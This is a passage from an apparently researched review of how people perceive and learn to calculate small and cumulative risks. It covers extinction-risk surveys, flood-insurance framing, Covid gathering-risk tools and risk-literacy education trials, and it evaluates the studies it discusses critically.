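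Simulation could make up for the small samples people see in ordinary life. Someone who clicks through 100 cases of a 1-in-1,000 harm will probably see no harm at all, but a computer can draw 100,000 cases in a moment. However, a summary of the results such as "99,900 unharmed, 100 harmed" is much like the one Yechiam and colleagues produced, and it might leave people less cautious than the probability alone would.

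### Familiar risks and estimates of human extinction

Comparisons with familiar risks help people judge scale when they estimate a probability themselves. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, demonstrated this in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. When Karger asked how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then said the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000.

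One good guess is little evidence that such comparisons help, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether they help on average. The three experiments in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) had mixed results. Seeing comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events and had less effect on estimates of more common ones. But people's estimates still depended heavily on whether they had to answer as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and the comparisons did not reduce this effect.

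The Institute has found a far larger shift. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance of various catastrophes. It also surveyed several hundred members of the public. The public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for specialists. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence, the public's median was 2%.

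The researchers then surveyed the same members of the public again, this time showing them a list of reference probabilities that included a coin toss, death by lightning and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

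The first of these estimates, 1 in 15 million, is 750,000 times smaller than the original 5%. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths on average, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government weighing the cost of a precaution against the deaths it might prevent could reach opposite conclusions from the two answers, even though the same people gave both.

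The list and the form of the answer changed at the same time, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. Either could matter a great deal. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% when they marked their answer on a line than when they wrote in a number. The difference was greatest among less numerate people.

The list may have anchored people's second answers by pulling their estimates towards the numbers on it, so those answers may not be more considered than the first, even though people had more information when they gave them. When the Institute repeated the exercise without the smallest reference probabilities, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely" and used whatever number expressed it. Percentages could push estimates up instead, because most people rarely use any below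 1%. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had expressed optimism about AI in an interview and put the chance of its causing human extinction at about 15%.

The survey shows that the public's answers are unstable, and that neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is good evidence of a firm belief. It can't show which is closer to the truth, because there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against. The 2015 experiments lend some support to the lower figure, since comparisons reduced gross overestimates. But the hazards in those experiments were already known to be rare, and people disagree about whether human extinction this century is too.

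Researchers can test the methods on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and the Forecasting Research Institute had begun to do so by 2024. It hadn't yet tried the reference list on specialists or superforecasters. In the discussion of the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee, speaking personally, said the size of the public's shift had surprised the team. The employee expected specialists to shift less because most already held considered views, and superforecasters to shift less because they are more fluent with probabilities.

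## How small risks add up over repeated exposure

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once over a 30-year mortgage. A buyer might reasonably ignore the risk for a single year, but the risk over the whole mortgage is much harder to ignore. Whether a probability is small enough to disregard therefore depends partly on how often a person will face it.

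The chance of at least one flood is awkward to calculate directly, because the flood could come in any year or in several. It is easier to work out the chance of escaping every time and subtract it from 1:

1. Call the chance of harm on one exposure p. The chance of escaping is then 1 − p, which is 0.99 for the flood.
2. Assume that the exposures are independent, meaning that what happens in one year doesn't change the chances in another. Then 99% of houses escape in the first year and 99% of those escape again in the second, so the chance of escaping both years is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801.
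3. Over n exposures, the chance of escaping every time is (1 − p)^n.
4. In every other case there is at least one harm, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Years | Chance of no flood | Chance of at least one flood | Result of adding 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 30 | 74% | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 100% |

For a house that floods once a century on average, the chance of at least one flood reaches 50% after 69 years. More than a third of such houses would go a whole century without a flood.

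Repeated exposure also widens the gap between two small risks. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) compares two blood-pressure drugs that harm 1% and 3% of their users each year. After ten years, the drugs have harmed about 10% and 26% of their users, so the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to about 17.

### When adding is close enough

Adding the yearly chances overstates the chance that a house will flood at least once, because it counts some houses more than once. Suppose 100 houses each face a 1% risk of flooding every year for 50 years. Adding gives 50, which is the right number of floods on average. But about 60 houses will have no flood, 31 will have one, 8 will have two and 1 will have three, so the 50 floods hit only about 40 houses.

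Adding up the risk from each exposure slightly overstates the chance of being harmed at least once, because it double-counts people who are harmed twice. The error is small when repeat harms are rare. If the sum is below 10%, it is too high by no more than about a twentieth. Suppose a daily pill carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious reaction each time. Over ten years, or 3,650 pills, adding gives 3.65%, while the formula for the chance of at least one reaction gives 3.58%. Adding is therefore accurate enough for practical purposes when harms are this rare. Thinking that the risk doesn't grow at all is a more serious mistake. Someone who puts the ten-year risk at 1 in 100,000 underestimates it by a factor of more than 3,500.

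Adding yearly risks gives a poor estimate of the total risk when the sum is large. For a yearly risk of 10%, adding gives 100% after ten years, when the true figure is 65%. After eleven years it gives 110%, which is impossible.

### When the risk does not grow

The formula assumes that the risks from each exposure are independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a drug gives 1% of people a rash when they first take it. If every patient has the same 1% risk with each dose, regardless of earlier reactions, about 26% will have had a rash after 30 doses. But if an inherited allergy causes the rash, the same 10 people in every 1,000 get it with every dose and the other 990 never do, so the figure after 30 doses is still 1%. Patients can't tell which case applies from a leaflet that gives only the risk from one dose.

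Many real risks are consistently higher for some people than for others. Applying the average risk to everyone then overstates how many people will be harmed over repeated exposures. For example, a contraceptive might fail for an average of 10% of users a year because half of them are careful and have a yearly risk of 2%, while the other half often forget it and have a risk of 18%. If every user had a 10% risk each year, 65% would become pregnant within ten years. With the unequal risks, 18% of the careful users and 86% of the forgetful ones would become pregnant, or 52% overall.

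The yearly risk can also change. If climate change raised the chance of a flood from 1% to 2% after the first ten years, the risk over 30 years would be 40% instead of 26%. The method still works, but the calculation has to use each year's own chance of avoiding a flood.

The formula works even for a harm that can happen only once, as long as everyone still exposed faces the same chance each time. McCloy and colleagues suggest otherwise, using the example of a game of Russian roulette with bullets in two of the six chambers and up to three shots. They count 15 possible sequences, 8 of which end in survival, and conclude that the chance of surviving is 8 in 15. But the sequences aren't equally likely. Dying at the first shot is only one of the 15, yet its chance is 1 in 3. If the player spins the cylinder before every shot, the formula correctly gives the chance of surviving all three as 2/3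 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%.

### Repeating the yearly figure or adding it up

McCloy and colleagues describe four studies that Doyle published in 1997 on how people without training estimate cumulative risks. In one scenario, a natural hazard damages 5 in every 1,000 homes each year. Participants estimated the chance that their home would be damaged at least once, or not at all, over periods from a month to 50 years. Other scenarios concerned contraceptives and the risk of pregnancy.

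Some people didn't see that the risk must keep rising over longer periods. When Doyle asked about the chance of at least one harm, 16% made this mistake with the natural hazard and 28% with contraceptives. When the question was about the chance of escaping harm, 25% with the natural hazard and 50% with contraceptives didn't see that it must keep falling. Many of them gave the one-year figure for every period. The higher error rates on this question are discouraging for anyone who wants to teach the formula, which begins with the chance of escaping harm.

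Most of the others tried to calculate an answer. To find the chance of at least one harm, the most common method was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years, which is the same as adding up the yearly chances. Some continued past 100%, while others abandoned the method when they reached it. Nobody used the correct method for this question, and only two used it to find the chance of escaping harm.

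Few people simply guessed, which helps teachers because a wrong method is easier to correct than no method. The mistakes were also less serious than the near-total failure rate suggests. For the natural hazard over 50 years, adding the yearly risks gives 25%, close to the correct answer of 22%, so a homeowner who added would have understood the danger quite well.

De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues found a similar split in an online survey about floods, reported in *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*. One group severely underestimated the cumulative risk and the other moderately overestimated it. This pattern would appear if some people repeated the yearly figure and others added it up. For a 1% yearly risk over 30 years, repeating gives 1% and adding gives 30%, while the correct answer is 26%.

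An average doesn't show this split. If half of a group answered 1% and half answered 30%, the mean would be 15.5%, although nobody answered near that. A campaign that told everyone "the risk is higher than you think" would help the first half and mislead the second. The distinction also matters for decisions, since De La Maza and colleagues found that people who underestimated the cumulative risk made riskier choices about insurance.

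### Following the people who are still unharmed

McCloy and colleagues tested two ways of helping people with these problems. One was to replace percentages with frequencies such as "30 out of every 100 people". The other was to direct attention to the people who had not yet come to harm.

Their first experiment had 37 participants, mostly undergraduates at Trinity College Dublin. One problem described a village where everyone has a 30% chance of catching an eye infection each year. Participants worked out, one year at a time, how many of 1,000 villagers would avoid infection, and then how many would catch it at least once in three years.

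The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the questions. One version kept asking about all 1,000 villagers. The other asked about those who were still healthy, such as how many of the 700 who avoided infection in the first year would also avoid it in the second. The answer is 490, and 343 of those avoid it in the third year too. The remaining 657 villagers have been infected at least once.

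| Average correct answers, out of 24 | Problem in percentages | Problem in frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyone | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Questions about those still unharmed | 21.7 | 22.3 |

People did much better when the questions asked about people who were still unharmed, but switching to frequencies made no reliable difference. Of the 19 people given questions about those still unharmed, 17 used the correct method on at least two of the three problems, compared with 7 of the other 18.

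The participants' rough work showed where the rest went wrong. McCloy and colleagues wrote a computer program that reproduces the correct method and both common errors. Suppose 1,000 people eat a fruit that makes 20% of them ill with each portion:

- **Correct method.** Take 20% of those still well, subtract it, and repeat both steps. The number still well goes from 800 to 640 to 512.
- **Subtracting a constant.** Work out the 20% only once, then subtract the same 200 people each time. The numbers are 800, 600 and 400. This is the same mistake as adding the yearly risks.
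- **Repeating the first answer.** Subtract the 200 from the original 1,000 every time. The numbers are 800, 800 and 800.

Each error leaves out one step of the correct method, so a person who makes it only needs to be reminded that the group has shrunk.

In a second experiment, 58 students were given the fruit problem and asked how many people would fall ill for the first time with each portion. The total after three portions is 200 + 160 + 128, or 488. In the group whose questions mentioned the people still well, 18 of 31 students got this right, compared with 7 of 27 in the other group. Of the 38 students who used the correct method, 13 made arithmetic errors, working without calculators.

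Neither experiment shows that students learned to work out cumulative risks. The helpful questions were in front of them while they worked, and the researchers didn't then test them on a new problem without such questions. The improvement is therefore an effect of how the problem was presented. It suggests what a lesson should contain, but a lesson would also have to teach students to extend the calculation from three exposures to thirty. They would need to see that taking 99% of what is left thirty times is the same as multiplying by 0.99 to the power of 30, which a calculator can work out at once.

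### Why counts of people are not enough

Natural frequencies are the best-known remedy for base-rate neglect, but they did little here. They help with a screening problem because whoever wrote the problem has already multiplied the base rate by the test's rates of correct and false positives.

The statement "30 out of every 100 villagers fall ill each year" doesn't make the cumulative risk easier to work out. It is a simple frequency for a single year, so the reader still has to realise that the next year's 30% applies to 700 people instead of 1,000. A version in true natural frequencies would solve the problem for the reader by stating that 700 of the 1,000 escape illness in the first year, 490 of those in the second and 343 of those in the third.

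McCloy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a natural sample would be for a cumulative risk, so their result does not refute the theory behind natural frequencies. The study also had only 9 or 10 people in each of its four groups, too few to detect a small or moderate benefit from using frequencies.

Drawing a frequency tree for a long series of exposures is tedious. Only the branch for people still unharmed has to continue, but it needs a new layer for every exposure. The counts also soon stop being whole numbers. If a million houses each face a 1% yearly risk of damage, 990,000 are expected to be undamaged after one year, 980,100 after two, 970,299 after three, and 960,596.01 after four.

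People learning about cumulative risk, like those learning about base rates, need to see which group a percentage refers to. They go wrong in screening problems by dividing by the wrong group, and in cumulative risk problems by applying the percentage to people who have already been harmed. This shared difficulty fits the nested sets account better than the idea that the mind is especially suited to counts.

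### Stating a flood risk over many years

A simpler approach is to calculate the cumulative risk for people. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that only 17% of the residents most affected had flood insurance. Official warnings usually give the chance of a flood in one year, which may seem too small to bother with. Six online experiments with a total of 9,851 participants examined how stating the same risk over a longer period affects insurance choices.

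In the second experiment, 2,076 people imagined owning a house and received $95 in a fictional currency. In each of 15 rounds, which represented years, they could buy insurance for 450 units or take a 1% chance of a flood that would cost 45,000 units. The researchers told half of them that the chance of a flood was 1% in one year and the other half that it was 26% over 30 years. To make the choices matter, the researchers paid about one in every hundred participants based on a randomly chosen round.

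| Experiment | People in the main comparison | Extra buyers in the first round with the 30-year figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble with no mention of floods | 1,076 | 12 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 15 points |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried forward | 1,051 | 13 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone US counties | 1,019 | 6 points |

The smaller effect in flood-prone counties may be due to how many people there bought insurance anyway, about 72% even with the one-year figure.

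The effect generally lasted across rounds, as the researchers had predicted, except in the flood-prone counties, where it disappeared in the round right after a flood and later returned. Earlier research had suggested that it would fade as rounds passed without a flood, since people who learn from experience tend to underrate rare harms. But all the rounds took place in one sitting, so they can't show how a homeowner would choose several years after reading a leaflet.

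These participants were given the compounded figure but didn't learn to calculate it. The effect exists only because most people don't do that calculation. Someone who could convert between the two statements would see that they describe the same risk and would make the same choice after reading either. In most of the experiments, the insurance cost the same as the average loss (1% of 45,000 is 450), so either buying or refusing it could be sensible, depending on how much a person minds risk.

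In the last two experiments, people only loosely connected the percentage with the period it covered. In the fifth, 1,081 people saw the same 1% yearly risk expressed as 1% in one year, 5% in 5 years, 10% in 10, 26% in 30 or 87% in 200. Each longer period raised first-round purchases by 14 to 17 percentage points over the one-year version, with no reliable difference among the longer periods. In the sixth, 2,303 people saw one of five percentages, given as the chance of a flood over either 10 or 200 years. A 26% chance means a yearly risk of about 3% over 10 years but about 0.15% over 200 years, yet people bought insurance at similar rates in the two cases. The longer period reliably reduced purchases only when the stated chance was 63%.

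The 5-year and 10-year figures also seem to have caused a new misunderstanding. Purchases dipped just after the fifth round among people with the 5-year figure and just after the tenth among those with the 10-year figure. Some apparently thought they were safe once the stated period had passed without a flood.

De La Maza and colleagues still make a good case for giving the long-term figure. They found that it could improve people's estimates and choices, and they argue that annual figures can expose people to dangers they would not accept if fully informed. A sensible compromise is to print both figures. In the flood-prone counties, people who saw both seemed to buy insurance at a rate between that of people who saw only the annual figure and that of people who saw only the long-term one, although the differences were small and uncertain.

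### Guessing the risk at a gathering

The same formula applies when the exposures are people instead of years. If a share p of the population is infected, the chance that a gathering of n people includes at least one infected person is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This assumes that infections are independent, which is only roughly true because members of a household tend to be infected together.

Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021), in *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*, used such estimates to try to change beliefs about Covid-19. People imagined a specific case of the virus spreading, estimated the chance of meeting an infected person at gatherings of various sizes, and then saw how far off they were. Those who had underestimated the risk came to see everyday activities as riskier and said they were less willing to do them. Both changes were still present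 one to three weeks later.

*Risks, real and imagined* (Bulley and Schacter, 2021) describes a companion trial by the same group, which randomly assigned 546 Americans aged 18 to 81 to one of three exercises. Some participants chose four possible dinner guests and imagined one of them bringing the virus, infecting the participant and putting a loved one in hospital. Others imagined the same events happening to a fictional character, and the rest imagined an unrelated story about rabbits falling ill. Everyone then estimated the chance of at least one infection in groups of 5 to 500 people and saw the correct figures for their own county.

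In one example from the game, a person guesses that there is a 19% chance that at least one person in a group of 25 is infected, then learns that the answer is 33%, which implies that about 1.6% of the population is infected. At that rate, the chance is about 8% for a group of 5, 55% for 50 and 80% for 100. Someone who saw several such answers might get a feel for how quickly the risk rises with group size and then levels off, but the game didn't show how to calculate it.

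One to three weeks later, people aged 60 and over who had imagined their own dinner rated everyday activities as riskier than older people in the other two groups did. They also said they had looked up more information about local risks. But Bulley and Schacter note that these participants' estimates had not become more accurate, so they may simply have become more cautious whatever the real risk. Everyone also got feedback through the estimation game, so the trial can't separate the effect of imagining from the effect of feedback.

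The group later put a similar quiz on a public website with a map of local Covid-19 risks. Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues analysed data from 11,169 users between September 2021 and January 2022 (*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, 2023). Users estimated the chance that at least one person was infected in a coffee shop with 20 people, a grocery shop with 50, a cinema with 100 and a graduation ceremony with 1,000. They then saw the correct answers.

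The 4,841 people who took the quiz underestimated the risk by only 2.5 percentage points on average, because large errors in both directions partly cancelled out. About 37% were too low by more than 10 points, 28% were too high by more than 10, and the rest were within 10 points of the correct answer. Quiz takers tended to overestimate the risk for 20 people and underestimate it for 100 and 1,000.

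This pattern could mean that people don't realise how quickly risk grows with the size of a crowd, but unsure people who answered near the middle of the scale would produce it too. The true risk is often low for 20 people and close to 100% for 1,000, so their answers would often be too high for the small crowd and too low for the large one. The quiz's sliders started at 50%, which may have encouraged such answers. Sinclair and colleagues excluded people who left all four sliders there, but not those who moved them only a little.

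After seeing the correct answers, users rated on a five-point scale whether they were now more or less willing to attend events. Those who had underestimated the risk were about half a point below "no change", those who had been roughly right were 0.3 below, and those who had overestimated it were at "no change". So the feedback appears to have affected mainly the people it should have made more cautious. But there was no comparison group, the users had sought out the website themselves, and they may have given the answer they thought was expected.

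The study did not test whether users' estimates improved. About 44% of users took the quiz more than once, sometimes for other places or on other days, but Sinclair and colleagues analysed only each person's first attempt. Later attempts could have given a hint of whether people had learned anything about how risk grows with numbers, although those who repeated the quiz were probably keener than the rest.

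### A step-by-step explanation

Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, came closest to teaching people where a cumulative risk comes from. A narrative visualisation is a series of pictures and short texts that shows the reader, step by step, how a number arises. Theirs was about a Thanksgiving dinner for ten people in a community where 4% of people had Covid-19.

On the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 1,592 Americans to one of four conditions: the seven-page explanation, a bar chart showing only the final risk, the chart with part of a personal story about catching the virus, or the full story alone. The main analysis covered the 532 people who planned to eat with others from outside their household.

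People who saw only the chart gave higher estimates of the risk afterwards, but their concern about infection fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while concern did not fall in the other groups. Concern was 5.5 points higher after the explanation than after the chart, adjusting for how worried people had been beforehand, but this difference missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were running many tests. When 407 of the participants answered a second survey about four weeks later, the groups did not differ reliably in concern, estimates of the risk or holiday plans.

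A second study, of another 1,592 people, used an imaginary disease and a shorter explanation. The chart's odd effect on concern did not recur. People who saw the explanation rated their understanding about 12 points higher out of 100, and their trust in the figures about 9 points higher, than those who saw only a picture of the result.

Fansher and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how well people felt they understood. This matters because the explanation led people to the wrong answer, a risk of 40%, which comes from adding 4% ten times. The correct figure is 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%. The error is modest for ten guests, but a reader who applied the same method to a party of 25 would conclude that an infected guest was certain to be there, when the chance is 64%.

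## Risk education for the general public and for schoolchildren

The Thanksgiving explanation dealt with a single dinner, and most courses in base rates teach university students one calculation. But someone reading about a new drug in a newspaper has to find the missing denominator, tell an absolute risk from a relative one, weigh the side effects and decide whether to believe the study. Researchers have tested a few programmes that teach several such skills together to ordinary adults and schoolchildren.

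### A booklet about health statistics

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth Medical School in the United States, wrote a booklet on understanding risk and tested it in two randomised trials. They published the results in *The effectiveness of a primer to help people understand risk* (2007). According to Dartmouth Medicine's *truth in numbers*, the booklet was an early version of *Know Your Chances* (Woloshin, Schwartz and Welch, 2008), a book for general readers.

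The book begins by teaching readers to ask "Out of how many?" when they see messages such as "Colon cancer will strike about 150,000 Americans". Dividing by the 300 million people in the country gives 5 in 10,000. Readers also have to choose the right group. Cervical cancer strikes about 13,000 Americans, but only women can get it, so the denominator is 150 million and the risk is about 9 in 100,000. Dividing by the whole population would halve that figure.

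Later chapters explain that a treatment helps people more if their risk is high to begin with, and that a better blood test result is worth less than a longer life. Charts give the chance of dying within ten years from various causes, with separate figures for smokers and people who have never smoked, so readers can compare the dangers. The last chapters cover exaggerated claims and the interests of the people who make them.

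The first trial had 334 participants, who had come to public lectures at the medical school. The second had 221 participants, all veterans or their relatives, whom the researchers recruited in the waiting areas of a veterans' hospital. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Simple Education Booklet Helps People Understand Health Risk Information* (2007), 80% of the first group had at least a college degree, while half of the second had gone no further than high school. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either the primer or a general health booklet from a government agency. Everyone then took a test on interpreting medical data, with a pass mark of 75 out of 100.

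| | Passed after the primer | Passed after the other booklet | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at public lectures | 74% | 56% | 81 and 75 |
| Veterans and their families | 44% | 26% | 69 and 62 |

The primer raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points in both trials, whereas several of the courses in base rates helped most those who were already good at mathematics. But the primer raised average scores by only 6 or 7 points out of 100, so many of the extra passes probably came from people who would have narrowly failed without it. Veterans and relatives who had read the primer also did worse than lecture-goers who hadn't.

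Dropouts make the second trial's result less certain. Only 85% of its primer group completed the trial, compared with 96% of the other group. If the pass rates exclude dropouts, counting them as failures would reduce the difference from 18 percentage points to about 12.

The primer increased people's interest in medical statistics, but it did not raise their confidence in interpreting them any more than the other booklet did. This may limit its practical value, because Bonner, Trevena and colleagues cite evidence in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* that being good with numbers leads to better health decisions mainly among people who are also confident with them. Woloshin, Schwartz and Welch did not test whether the primer affected people's decisions.

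The trials' abstract also doesn't report a delayed test, so it's unclear whether the benefit lasted for months or vanished within a day, as it did in the number-line trial. The published scores cover the whole test, so they don't show whether readers got better at judging a risk as small as 9 in 100,000.

### Teaching children to question treatment claims

The Informed Health Choices project teaches people in East Africa to judge claims about treatments, such as a claim that a herb cures fevers because it cured a neighbour's. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention on the ability* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. The researchers randomly chose half the schools to receive a textbook with a comic-book story, exercise books and a two-day workshop for teachers. The teachers then gave nine 80-minute lessons over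 one term to children mostly aged 10 to 12. The other schools carried on as usual.

The lessons covered 12 ideas, including that one person's experience is a poor guide to whether a treatment works and that a fair comparison needs groups that are alike at the start.

At the end of the term, 69% of the taught children and 27% of the untaught ones passed a multiple-choice test by answering at least 13 of 24 questions correctly. A year later, 80% and 51% passed the same test. The gap narrowed from 42 percentage points to 29 because the untaught children improved more. They were a year older by then, and many had seen the questions before. Nsangi and colleagues estimated larger effects, 50 points and then 40, using a statistical model that allows for differences between schools.

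Only 62% of the children in the schools with lessons and 45% of those in the other schools took the later test. The researchers calculated that the taught children's average score would still have been 6 percentage points higher if the untaught children who missed the test had done as well as the best of the taught children.

Only a small part of this result concerns probability. None of the 12 ideas involves calculating a risk or comparing the size of two risks. The closest is the idea that small studies can give misleading results. If 1 of 10 patients who take a new drug falls ill, and 2 of 10 who don't take it fall ill, the difference could easily be due to chance. A year after the lessons, 50% of the children who were taught answered both questions about this idea correctly, compared with 33% of the others.

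The taught children also did somewhat better on an idea the lessons had left out, that two things can occur together without one causing the other. Both questions on this idea were answered correctly by 36% of the taught children and 27% of the untaught children.

### A podcast for the parents

Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents*, tested whether a podcast could teach nine ideas to parents of children in the same trial. Nearly all the ideas came from the children's lessons. They randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either the podcast or ordinary public announcements about health. About half of the parents had no more than a primary education. Research assistants visited the parents weekly for seven to ten weeks to play the episodes, which totaled about an hour and a half. Parents needed 11 correct answers out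 of 18 to pass the test.

| | Taught: passed | Untaught: passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, end of term | 69% | 27% | 42 points |
| Children, one year later | 80% | 51% | 29 points |
| Parents, soon after the podcast | 71% | 38% | 33 points |
| Parents, one year later | 47% | 39% | 8 points |

The pass marks were different, so average scores are a fairer comparison. Over the year, the taught children's lead over the untaught ones fell from 19 percentage points to 16, while the parents' lead fell from 15 to 6.

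Semakula and colleagues suggest two reasons. Adults may find it harder than children to learn new ways of thinking and give up old beliefs. The parents also had much less teaching. They listened alone and did no exercises, while the children had about 12 hours of lessons with discussion and practice.

The teachers' results suggest that age was not the main problem. The teachers took the same test as the children. At the end of the term, 72% of those who had given the lessons got at least 20 of the 24 questions right, compared with 15% of teachers in the other schools. A year later the figures were 68% and 22%, so the teachers who had given the lessons kept most of their advantage. But they were better educated than most of the parents, and explaining the ideas to a class for a whole term had given them a lot of practice.

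The children may have passed on some of what they learned to their parents. After a year, parents of children at schools that taught the lessons scored about 4 percentage points higher than the other parents. There was no such difference at the first test.

The idea that parents remembered best, that treatments can be harmful, could be a problem when a harm is rare. A year later, the podcast group was still about 20 points ahead on this idea, but it had no advantage on the idea that treatments usually have both benefits and harms. Semakula and colleagues think most people already know to weigh the two. But a parent who remembers that a vaccine can cause harm also needs to know how often it does, and none of the nine ideas covers that.

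### Older students in three countries

*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomised trials from Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, covering 244 secondary schools and 11,344 students with an average age of nearly 16. Half of the schools gave ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas. The pass mark on the test was 9 out of 18, which about 11% of students would reach by guessing.

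At the end of the term, 58% of the taught students and 26% of the untaught students passed. A year later, 53% and 29% did, so about three quarters of the difference remained. Chesire and colleagues report 88% retention, but they compare the taught students only with their own earlier results. About a quarter of all students missed the later test.

The idea most relevant to the size of a risk reduction was that people shouldn't expect treatments to have large, dramatic effects. Students appear to have kept nearly 90% of what they had learned about it after a year, although Chesire and colleagues report that they lost half. Their table lists 21.3% of the taught students as answering both questions correctly after a year, but the counts beside that figure, 1,270 out of 4,324, make 29.4%. The 90% estimate uses the second figure.

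The researchers also asked ten students in each school to describe a health claim they had come across in the past week, say what it was based on and judge how reliable it was. Of those who tried, 23% of the taught students and 12% of the untaught ones got every step right, so the lessons seem to have nearly doubled a low success rate. The two groups gave much the same reasons for following or ignoring the advice.

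The lessons may have misled some students too. Half of the teachers said they had seen students relying on claims that the lessons had used as examples of what not to trust.

### What children can do with counts

In *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) gave children in Berlin problems with the same structure as the mammography problem. None of the children had studied probability at school. In one problem, 5 of every 20 students at a school of magic have a wand, and 4 of those 5 also have a magic hat. Of the 15 students without a wand, 12 have a hat. The children had to work out how many of the students with a hat have a wand, which is 4 out of 16.

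Some children read only the counts. Others also saw an icon array, which in this problem was a picture of all 20 students with their hats and wands. They could find the answer by counting, without adding written numbers. The researchers accepted only exact answers. Combining the first two experiments gives these results:

| | Correct with counts alone | Correct with counts and an icon array |
|---|---|---|
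| Second grade (about 7 years old) | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth grade (about 9 years old) | 34% | 59% |

In another experiment, seventh-graders solved about two thirds of the problems with counts alone. Children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, solved half the problems when they had icon arrays. In an earlier study in Beijing that used percentages, no child solved any problems.

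The fourth-graders' 59% is well above the 24% of adults who succeed with natural frequencies, but the children had smaller numbers, a picture, and an example that an experimenter had worked through with them.

These are format effects, not evidence of learning, because the experiments did not compare children who had lessons with children who did not. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that schools should change how they teach statistical thinking. The results suggest that lessons could start with counts years before children can manage percentages, but only a trial of such lessons could show what children would remember.

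None of the problems involved anything very rare. The younger children's problems used no number above 30, so the rarest condition they could include was 1 in 30. The older children's problems used numbers up to 100.

### A seminar for medical students

Trainee doctors have a stronger reason to learn these calculations. In *Can positive expectations help to improve the learning of risk literacy?*, Benson, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) studied a two-and-a-half-hour seminar for second-year medical students in Germany, who filled in frequency trees and practised explaining a test result to a patient. To test whether students would learn more if the seminar sounded less threatening, the researchers randomly chose four of the eight classes to hear that it was about communication and told the other four that it was about statistics, but kept the content the same.

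The students answered seven of the ten questions from the Quick Risk Test at the beginning and again at the end. This multiple-choice test covers the basic statistics of screening, including sensitivity, base rates and positive predictive values. Its developers had earlier given the full test to final-year medical students, whose median score rose from 54% to 92% after 90 minutes of training.

Students who heard that the seminar was about communication improved by 3.1 questions on average, and the others improved by 2.2. Benson and colleagues conclude that the friendlier description helped. However, both groups finished with almost the same score, and the communication group improved more because it started lower. The description can't have caused the difference in starting scores, since students took the first test before they heard it. The analysis also treats the 192 students as if they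 were assigned individually, but the researchers assigned eight whole classes. It may therefore underestimate how much the results could differ by chance.

Both groups improved a great deal, but every student attended the seminar and answered the same questions twice within a few hours. Without an untaught group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice. There was also no later test. The primer's 18 points are smaller than these gains, but they are better evidence that teaching works because the primer's readers had a comparison group.

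### The public compared with students

These trials give some reason for optimism about teaching the public. Veterans with little formal education learned from a booklet, and children in Ugandan schools still remembered most of what they had learned a year later. A year is longer than anyone has followed the students who took courses in base rates.

But the two groups were mostly studying different things. The students had to turn percentages into a positive predictive value, while the public had to interpret medical data or decide whether to trust a claim. Someone who remembers for a year that anecdotes are unreliable may not remember a calculation with five or six steps. None of the trials with the public reports a separate result for that calculation.

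These studies hardly cover rare harms. The book that grew out of the primer teaches readers to work out risks as low as 9 in 100,000, but we can't tell from the trials' overall scores whether readers could do this. The Informed Health Choices lessons don't ask children to judge small probabilities, and the problems that give children counts don't involve probabilities nearly that small. The number-line trial is still the clearest evidence on teaching the public to compare health risks.

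Reviews of the research add little. A systematic review of school courses on judging health claims, described by Chesire and colleagues, found only one randomised trial. That trial compared two ways of teaching statistical reasoning and did not measure how long the learning lasted. In 2021, Bonner and colleagues knew of no systematic review of numeracy research. They advise people who write for patients to do the arithmetic for their readers, partly because about 19% of adults in 23 mostly wealthy countries can only count, sort and do basic sums.

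A course for the public would also have to begin with more basic material than one for medical students. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey of a representative sample of Americans in which 30% could not convert 1% into 10 in 1,000, and 75% could not convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage.

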